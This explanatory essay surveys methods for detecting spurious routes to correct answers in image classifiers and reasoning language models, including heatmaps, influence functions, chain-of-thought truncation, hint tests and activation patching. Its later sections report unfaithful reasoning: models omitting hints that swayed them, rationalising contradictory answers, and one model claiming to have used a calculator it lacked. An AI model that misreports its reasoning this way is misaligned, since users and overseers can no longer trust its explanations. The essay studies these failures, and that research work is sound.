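*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The two were about equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%. But the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The older classifier no longer detected a horse when the researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, and it labeled a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

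People had first spotted this by looking at individual heatmaps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search with spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in a class and shrink it to a small grid.
2. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
3. Look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. A matrix built from the links has about as many eigenvalues near zero as there are well-separated groups.
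4. Show a person examples from each group.

For the horse pictures, the method found four groups. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The method also found that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain strips that the software had added to make pictures square, a cue that people had missed when they looked through the heatmaps. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score.

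Grouping explanations makes it possible to count the answers that rely on a spurious cue. If N is the number of correct answers, n the number in a group that relies on the cue, and d the fraction of that group that turns wrong when the cue is removed, the group contributes between nd/N and n/N to the spurious share. The tag was on a fifth of the horse pictures, but tagged pictures may make up a different share of the correct answers. Suppose a classifier recognises all 20 tagged horses in a set of 100 but only 56 of the 80 untagged ones. Tagged pictures then make up 20 of its 76 correct answers, or 26%. If the tagged horses are otherwise no harder to recognise, it would have recognised about 14 of them without the tag, so only 6 of the 76 answers (8%) depended on the tag. The other 14 are like the clear horse with a watermark, and whether they count as spurious depends on the definition.

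The groups can also be wrong. Anders and colleagues tested the method by training ten networks on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the examples of one digit for each network. The method clearly separated the coloured digits for six of the networks. One of the other four often mistook coloured digits for the digit that had been coloured in training, but its heatmaps didn't show this. They also ranked the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large image benchmark, by how distinctly their heatmaps formed groups, then checked 103 classes by eye. A high rank was a strong sign of an artefact, but some of the 20 lowest-ranked classes also contained one. A count based on groups therefore needs the same correction for missed cases and false alarms as a count based on graders.

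### When is a feature a bad reason?

Someone still has to decide which groups are spurious. In the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which Anders and colleagues considered a spurious cue. The hurdles in the horse pictures are a harder case, because a hurdle is some evidence that a horse is nearby. Similarly, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them. Water is a reasonable clue in holiday photographs, but the classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

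A heatmap cannot show whether a feature is good grounds for an answer, because that depends on facts outside the model. A hospital's label on an X-ray may predict disease in one set of patients and be useless in another. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, say that deciding whether a cue is spurious ultimately requires expert knowledge of the subject.

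A correct answer can depend on the relevant parts of the input and still come from unsound reasoning. Attribution shows which parts mattered but not what the model did with them. For example, a solver can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing both numbers by 16 or by wrongly cancelling the 6s, and both methods use the digits of the fraction.

### Models trained without labels

Developers often build a classifier on top of a larger model that learned from unlabelled data. If the larger model relies on a bad cue, every classifier built on it may rely on that cue too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported such cues in systems that learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) then looked for them in general-purpose image models. They used a version of LRP that explains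 why a model treats two pictures as similar by scoring pairs of features, one from each picture.

One such model, PubMedCLIP, represented X-rays of COVID patients as similar partly because the images had similar text printed on them. A classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from the more varied of its two data sources. Another system detected manufacturing defects partly through fine-grained image noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the images, the noise disappeared and the system missed 26% of defects instead of 4%.

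The fall in accuracy after *adding* a cue is a poor estimate of how many correct answers relied on that cue. CLIP, a widely used image model, relied on logos to recognise garbage trucks. When Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a logo onto every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This shows that logos can mislead the classifier, but most of the lost answers were about pictures that originally had no such logo, so those answers can't have relied on one. Removing the cue from pictures that have it gives a better estimate.

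### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its heatmaps with those from a network trained on the true labels. If a heatmap explains what a model has learned, it should change a great deal in both cases.

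Plain gradients passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, failed because its heatmaps barely changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With several blocks of the network randomised, a bird was still visible in the heatmap, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies by the input, so the input's shape shows through whatever the weights are. A bright watermark on a dark background would show through in the same way.

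Versions of LRP have had similar trouble. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP heatmaps still showed the bird after several network blocks were randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested a newer variant by randomising the last three layers of an image network. The rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after was about 1.00, though a measure of visual similarity fell to roughly 0.5.

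*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the checks' results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. A method can also pass both checks and still be useless for its intended purpose, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. The copyright tag finding is secure mainly because Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried both removing and adding the tag, and the answers changed.

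### Cues that nobody suspects

In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user isn't looking for. They took hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of the training pictures. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched the model's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

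The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged pictures matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
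| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but on the dog pictures they highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it. Counting highlighted tags would therefore greatly exaggerate the share of correct outputs that come from spurious routes. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

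The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for a model that relied on a spurious cue was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation it was 3, so the typical participant doubted the model but did not reject it. The median was 2 in only one group, whose members knew about the possible cues and saw scores for how strongly the model responded to named concepts, including the cue.

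*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different methods do this. The strips around the aeroplanes, for example, were found without anyone suspecting them beforehand, but they were visible, always in the same place and common enough to form a group. A cue that is rare or spread over the whole picture would be much harder to find.

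### Tracing an answer to training examples

Attribution can also point to the training data. The direct way to measure an example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but this is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which estimates what would happen if the example counted slightly more in training. For a training example z and a question q, the estimated effect on the model's error L is

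influence(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the example shifts the model's weights, H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain those weights, and ∇L(q) converts the change in weights into a change in error on the question. A negative value means the example reduced that error.

For the blurred horse, the most helpful training examples should include other horses with watermarks. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in a 2022 study, where pictures with a spurious cue made up more of the top-ranked training examples when the model relied on that cue. But the investigator had to start from a test picture that contained the cue, and so had to suspect it already.

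The same scores could help show whether a language model recalled an answer or derived it. If the model recalled the answer, the most influential documents should include one that gives both the problem and its answer. If it derived the answer, the influence should be spread over many documents that solve similar problems with different numbers. This evidence would not be conclusive, because one web page may contain both the answer and a clear explanation of the method, and the model could have learned either from it.

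Influence scores are uncertain because a training example that mattered in one run may matter less in another. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces parts of a language model to the training examples that shaped them, then changes the training data to check whether those parts develop differently.

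### Why long answers are harder

An image classifier gives only an answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of words before its answer, and each word depends on all the earlier ones. In the cafeteria problem, the model writes 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. An attribution method will give most of the credit for the final 9 to the "3 + 6" just before it, and little to the 23 and 20 in the question. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the model ignored those two numbers.

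The remedy is to trace the credit back in stages. If the written 3 gets 60% of the credit for the answer, and the 23 gets half the credit for that 3, then the 23 gets 30% by that path. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations in which a model works through a task over several turns. On one set of conversations, simple attribution based on the model's attention found 18% of the original sources, while the staged version found 87%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) takes a similar approach to reasoning about images. But errors build up with each stage. If each one keeps 90% of the credit in the right place, only about 35% is still in the right place after ten stages.

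Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, avoid the stages by explaining the whole response at once. They hold the reasoning and answer fixed, blank out the words of the prompt, and measure how much less probable the response becomes. They then divide this change among the prompt's words, giving positive scores to words that supported the response and negative scores to words that opposed it.

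To test the scores, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked words first and tracked how quickly the response became improbable. On 100 competition mathematics problems answered by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, DeltaTrace scored 0.232 on this test, where lower is better, and the six other methods scored between 0.349 and 0.388. It was also best on nine of the other twelve tasks. The test shows that the method finds words the response depends on, but a recalled response would also depend on words in the question. If the word "cafeteria" mattered as much as the numbers, that would suggest recall.

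Other researchers score the reasoning itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, analyze whole sentences and find that a few, typically ones that make a plan or go back on an earlier step, have an outsized influence on what follows. The method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) requires a number of model runs that grows only in proportion to the number of reasoning steps. Computation is a constraint because the text can be long. The failed agent tasks in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) averaged more than 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many to trace neuron by neuron in one go.

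Even an accurate score for a step doesn't show whether the step is sound. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that text with a negative score may be a wrong turn that the model had to explore before finding the right solution. A false statement can also get a high positive score if the correct answer followed from it.

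## Intervening on the written reasoning and on the network

An attribution score is evidence, but not proof, that the answer depended on some part of the response. Causal interventions on the written reasoning or on the network's internal activity test that dependence directly.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest intervention is truncation, in which researchers keep the first part of a chain of thought, delete the rest and make the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the deleted text. If the answer changes, the deleted text affected it, though possibly not through its meaning. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought, perhaps because extra text of any kind lets the network do more computation.

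Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn truncation into a score called the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Suppose a chain has T tokens. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

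JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Take a puzzle with four steps: start with 7, add 5, multiply by 3, subtract 6 and halve the result. The steps give 12, 36, 30 and 15. To keep the sum short, cut the chain after each step instead of each token. The probabilities below are invented:

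| How the model gets 15 | Probability of 15 after steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 | CIR | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the answer to this puzzle | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | Spurious |
| Works everything out internally before writing | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | Sound |
| Works it out in writing, step by step | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.98 | 0.52 | Sound |
| Writes 7 + 5 = 13, then 13 × 3 = 36 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.98 | 0.52 | Spurious |

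The answer is fixed before the reasoning begins in the first two rows and depends on the final step in the last two. The divergence between 0.10 and 0.98 is 0.69, and this divergence occurs at three of the four cuts, so CIR is 3 × 0.69 / 4 = 0.52.

CIR separates the top half of the table from the bottom half, but each half contains a sound route and a spurious one. The hidden computation may be sound even when the written text didn't cause the answer and is therefore an unreliable explanation of it. The text may also cause a correct answer despite containing errors, if two of them cancel out.

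Yu and colleagues also define a sufficiency score. They delete the final answer from the chain and have a second model, the verifier, predict it twice, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. A chain that contains 12, 36 and 30, followed by an instruction to halve the result, would score 1. A chain that contains only an instruction to carry out the operations in order would probably score 0, because the verifier would need the question to identify the operations. The score doesn't measure whether the steps are right, so the chain with the cancelling errors would probably also score 1.

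Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle using outcome rewards. During training, CIR rose on some tasks and fell on others, and it ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. They take a CIR close to 0 as a sign that the model had settled on its answer before it began to write. That is reasonable for values very near 0, but a low CIR can have another cause, because the score is an average over the whole chain. If a model needs its first 100 tokens to reach an answer and then uses another 900 to check it, CIR cannot exceed 0.1.

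A high CIR can also mislead. *CRoS* (2026) reports that rewarding models for a high CIR shortened their chains to 316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890 under outcome rewards alone, and that only 31% of the steps were informative, compared with 52%. Any cut to a short chain removes a lot of what the model needs.

### When the answer settles

Truncation can also show where in the chain the answer becomes fixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. To keep only chains that made a difference, they discarded cases in which the model was already right without any reasoning.

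Confidence usually rose in one jump. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest on competition mathematics. The jump came 43–68% of the way through its chains, depending on the benchmark. In Google's Gemma 4, it often came 13–23% of the way through. Much of the text after the jump consisted of rechecking and expressions of doubt.

The researchers then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

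This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. When Scalena and colleagues made changes before the jump, they also deleted all the later text, so the model had nothing to help it recover, whereas changes after the jump left the earlier reasoning intact. Even so, changing half of the later numbers overturned 28% of the answers, so the later text had some effect.

The later text can also be useful when the answer stays the same. It may be checking earlier steps, and a check that finds no errors should leave the answer unchanged. To learn whether the check works, researchers have to introduce an error and see whether the model catches it.

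In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Besides forcing early answers, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the model's final answer from its internal activity. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from the start, long before another model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

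They also measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy grew along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gap differed less between the two question types, at 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science.

An early answer to a recall question is rarely a sign of a spurious route. A model that has learned the capital of Australia has good grounds for its answer and nothing to work out, though the reasoning it writes beforehand may not affect the answer. On the science questions, an answer fixed from the start would be more suspicious, but there the models seem to have depended on at least some of their reasoning.

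### Corrupting and deleting steps

Truncation removes both the content of the text and the room it gives the model to compute. Corruption changes the content and leaves most of the text in place. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, applied it to problems that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there. The results for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, were:

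| Questions | Original accuracy | Continuations that followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School-level word problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Only the word problems had their numbers or operations changed, so the alterations differed between sets, but difficulty mattered more than the kind of alteration. When Jia and Mu instead inserted misleading statements into the word problems, only 6.5% of continuations went wrong, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic.

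If inserting an error into the written reasoning makes the answer wrong, the model was relying on the text, or at least did not notice the error. If the answer stays correct, the altered step didn't control it, but the model may still have used its written reasoning by noticing the error and writing new steps that led to the answer. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recovery from open correction, but the split depended heavily on the instructions they gave the model that judged the responses. Across four sets of instructions, the share of still-correct answers classed as silent recovery ranged from 4% to 89%.

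Recovery from a faulty chain of thought is often desirable. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that when a model can produce the right answer without the chain, giving that answer may be better than following the faulty chain, even though the chain then misrepresents how the model reached it.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known estimate of low-impact steps. It reports that roughly 30–60% of recent open models' reasoning steps had minimal causal effect on their answers to competition mathematics problems. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

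They make the model answer immediately after a given step, then repeat this with the step's numbers slightly changed. Let a be the resulting change in the probability of the model's final answer when the earlier steps are intact, and b the change when the earlier steps are corrupted too. The step's score is

(|a| + |b|) / 2

The second term credits a step that can correct the answer when the earlier reasoning is wrong, as a good check should. A step has minimal effect if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning the change moves the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average.

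This definition underrates early steps. In the four-step puzzle, suppose the model works in writing and someone changes the first result from 12 to 14. If the model must answer immediately, its probability of answering 15 will be about 0.10 with or without the change, because three steps remain. The first step would then score close to 0, even though every later step depends on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, which this effect would produce. The 30–60% figure therefore probably overestimates how much of the reasoning the models could have done without.

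Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished chains and found that accuracy barely fell. But the later steps already built on the deleted ones. Once the puzzle's chain contains 30, a reader can delete 12 and 36 and still get 15. Deletion shows that the finished text contains more than the answer requires, but the model may still have needed all of it to write the last step.

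A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned chains, and it learned to write shorter ones from scratch. On competition problems, the average length of its chains fell by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens (the paper reports a 66% reduction), while its accuracy stayed at 88%. Once trained, the model could therefore do without at least a third of the original text and remain as accurate.

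When models reason at length, more of their steps may have little effect on the outcome. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that steps with a large effect were substantially more common when a model's thinking mode was off than when it was on.

### Hints, and answers that come first

Researchers can also add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it. If the chain of thought then never mentions the professor, it leaves out a cause of the answer. If the model already answered B without the hint, the test can't show whether the hint influenced it.

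*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36% while the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a comparison in which models that reason at length mentioned a planted hint in 59% of cases, against 7% for other models. In the paper's own tests, models that reason at length were no more likely than others to mention biases that nobody had planted, such as a preference for applicants from certain groups.

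The spurious share counts only correct answers, so it excludes answers that a hint makes wrong. A hint that points to the right option would be more useful. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% when the hint was present, at least 20 of every 80 correct answers, or 25%, would depend on it. But this estimate would apply only to questions with that hint, and most questions don't have one.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, hold the answer fixed in a different way, by having a model state its answer first and explain it afterwards. They call this answer-conditioned probing. They then insert a few stray words into the question, chosen to disrupt the explanation without changing the answer. In one example, Joan, Sally and Jessica have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, 16 in all. With stray words in the question, DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered 16, but its explanation included a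 nonexistent fourth owner with 2 more balloons and reached a total of 18.

On school-level word problems, between 4.0% and 17.9% of each of the five models' originally correct answers stayed correct but came with a faulty explanation. Many others became wrong. Among the answers that stayed correct, 9% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 47% of Zephyr-7B's had faulty explanations. Zephyr's percentage is based on only about 34 answers, because it had solved a tenth of the problems without writing the steps first.

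These percentages don't estimate how often correct answers come from spurious routes in ordinary use. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have caused it, whether the explanation is good or bad. Jiang and colleagues also searched for words that would cause trouble, and the rate for Llama-3-8B was 14.7% with those words but 10.0% with randomly inserted ones. The study shows that a correct answer and a bad explanation can easily occur together, but it doesn't show how the model chose the answer.

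### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

For questions without hints or stray words, the most useful rates come from Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models yes-or-no comparison questions, such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and separately asked each question with the names swapped, so one answer should be yes and the other no. A model that argues for "yes" both times has probably written its reasons to suit an answer it already favoured, which is called post-hoc rationalisation.

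The test covered 7,400 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as a rationalisation if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on that topic. The rates included:

| Model | Pairs showing post-hoc rationalisation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 16.3% |
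| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 3.2% |

The model is right in about half of the contradictory responses. When asked to compare the release dates of two films, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" 25 times out of 25, and 23 times out of 25 when the films were swapped in the question. It gave different dates for a film whose real date it did not know. Since "yes" is the correct answer to one of the two questions, the model got that one right without knowing the date.

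The rate of contradictory pairs can be roughly converted into a spurious share. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to both questions in 16% of pairs and reasons soundly about all the others. It gets 92% of the questions right, and 8 of those 92 points come from the contradictory pairs, so its spurious share is about 9%. Real models are less consistent and make other kinds of error.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. The written reasoning would then be a real cause of the answer rather than a rationalisation. This hardly affects the spurious share, because a model that changes a film's date with the wording of the question has poor grounds for its answer either way.

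The questions were harder than most comparisons people make. The researchers sorted the items by size or date and paired neighbours, so the values were often close, and many of the contradictory pairs turned out to be ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also sometimes decline to answer instead of guessing. It declined at least once in ten tries on 55% of the questions with a short thinking budget, but on only 14% with the maximum budget, where it also rationalised more often.

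All these models are well behind the current leaders. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so outside researchers can cut or corrupt reasoning only in open models such as Kimi-K2.6.

### Inside an addition

Changing the written reasoning cannot show what a model computes but doesn't write down. To study that computation, researchers intervene on the network itself, often with activation patching, which Sun and colleagues used on graders. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find out how language models do short sums without written steps.

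For the prompt "226 − 68 =", the researchers replace the activity of one part of the network with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and check whether 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely. If so, that part carries information the answer depends on. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may carry the same information.

In Llama 3 8B, a small set of components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these sums. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others responded to features such as an even first number. Each neuron made certain answers slightly more likely, and the model produced the right answer because many neurons raised its probability. Nikankin and colleagues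 call this a "bag of heuristics".

To test this account, they switched off all the neurons of one type and gave the model sums to which that type applied. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It did not fall to zero, because other types of neuron still favoured the right answer.

For numbers of this size, adding with such a collection of rules is unintended but not spurious, like the search for the six primes. Schools don't teach this method, but several partial rules together can be good grounds for an answer. If a result lies between 150 and 165 and ends in 8, it must be 158. The network's rules are less exact than that, since they raise probabilities and sometimes fail to apply when they should. Still, the method usually gives the right answer in this range, and the answer depends on the numbers in the question.

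The conclusion may differ for longer numbers. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers up to 1,000, which Llama 3 reads as single tokens. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work on ten-digit sums, where errors tend to be off by one because noise disturbs the carry from one digit to the next. The column method that children learn works for numbers of any length. Whether the network's method counts as sound therefore depends on whether ten-digit sums are relevantly similar to three-digit ones, as they are for someone using a model to do accounts.

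Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests a more general method. It describes a group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that handles both ordinary sums and questions about days and months. To find the month six months after August, the network converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts that to February. It represents a number by its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds each kind of remainder separately.

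The researchers confirmed part of this by changing the internal sum and observing that the month changed too. But they had to amplify the signal well beyond its natural strength, and the accompanying paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), says that these features alone may not fully override later computation. If the account is right, the model's use of one mechanism for several tasks is good evidence that it has learned something general about addition.

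How general a model's method becomes may depend on its training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that large models' training data never required them to learn a systematic carry, and shows that a small network can learn one for multiplication if the numbers are suitably formatted. A network that learned to add in clock arithmetic has a circuit that also solves sums that were not in its training data, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for understanding.

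Tracing a model's internal computation can also expose a guess. In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached three answers. For the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64, as its text implied. For the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and seems to have guessed. When the user suggested an answer to a cosine problem, the model fitted its steps to that answer. Such tracing comes closest to classifying individual answers, but we can't estimate a rate from three hand-picked cases.

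### From causal effects to a spurious share

In ordinary use, a model can write faulty reasoning even when its hidden computation is sound. Arcuschin and colleagues found an example in a word problem about Raj, who has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0. It then used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change, and got the right answer. The model evidently had the correct relationship available when it wrote the second equation. A strict grader would mark the solution as flawed, even though the model didn't get the answer by luck.

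To get a spurious share, we need to know whether the text determined the answer and also whether the route that did determine it was sound. Let d be the fraction of correct answers that depended on the written reasoning. Let u be the fraction of *those* answers whose reasoning was unsound, and h the fraction of the remaining answers whose hidden route was unsound. Then

spurious share = d × u + (1 − d) × h

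Suppose truncation and corruption show that 60% of a model's correct answers depended on the text, and graders find unsound reasoning behind 10% of those. That makes 6% of all correct answers spurious. The spurious fraction of the other 40%, h, could be anything from 0 to 1, so the total spurious share could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

Interventions on the text can estimate d, but many answers depend partly on the text and partly on hidden computation, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Graders can estimate u if they look only at answers that depended on the text. None of the studies described here measured h, and none estimated both d and u for the same set of correct answers.

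Researchers can estimate h by forbidding written reasoning and changing the numbers in the question, as in the cafeteria example. A model that still gets the new versions right must have a hidden method that works. Patching could then test that method. If researchers can find where the network represents the four-step puzzle's intermediate result of 36, they can replace it with 40 and see whether the answer changes from 15 to 17.

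## Training that rewards only the final answer

An outcome reward gives equal credit to every response with the right answer, so training strengthens a response that cancels the 6s in 16/64 as much as one that simplifies the fraction properly. Over many responses, though, training strengthens some routes more than others.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early DeepMind paper that compares the two kinds of feedback on school-level word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. In the outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones with the right answer. The process-based versions learned from solutions written by people, or from a reward model trained on people's judgments of individual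 steps.

People then read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems from each version and checked each for a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution.

| Training | How the researchers picked one of 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
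| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then rewards for each step | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from a reward model | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

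The first two versions were about equally accurate, but the one trained only on final answers had flawed reasoning behind nearly twice as many of its correct answers. But the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a flaw and 31.7% if one was enough.

The last row is surprising because that reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores agreed better with people's judgments of the steps than with those labels. One plausible reason is that solutions with a bad step usually reach a wrong answer, so a model that learns to predict wrong answers also learns to recognise bad steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to their set of problems.

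The study gives no flaw rate for the model before any training, so it doesn't show that outcome rewards made the reasoning worse. The closest before-and-after comparison is between the second and third rows, where adding outcome rewards to a model that had learned from human solutions left the flaw rate about the same.

### Why sound reasoning can still win

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the strongest argument for outcome rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they prove that such rewards favour sound reasoning if sound chains of thought reach the right answer more often than unsound ones do.

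The proof covers a simplified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Each response in a group receives a reward R of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not, and training makes it more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.

Let p be the fraction of chains that are sound, a the probability that a sound chain gives the right answer, and b the same probability for an unsound chain. In a large group,

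μ = pa + (1 − p)b and σ = √(μ(1 − μ))

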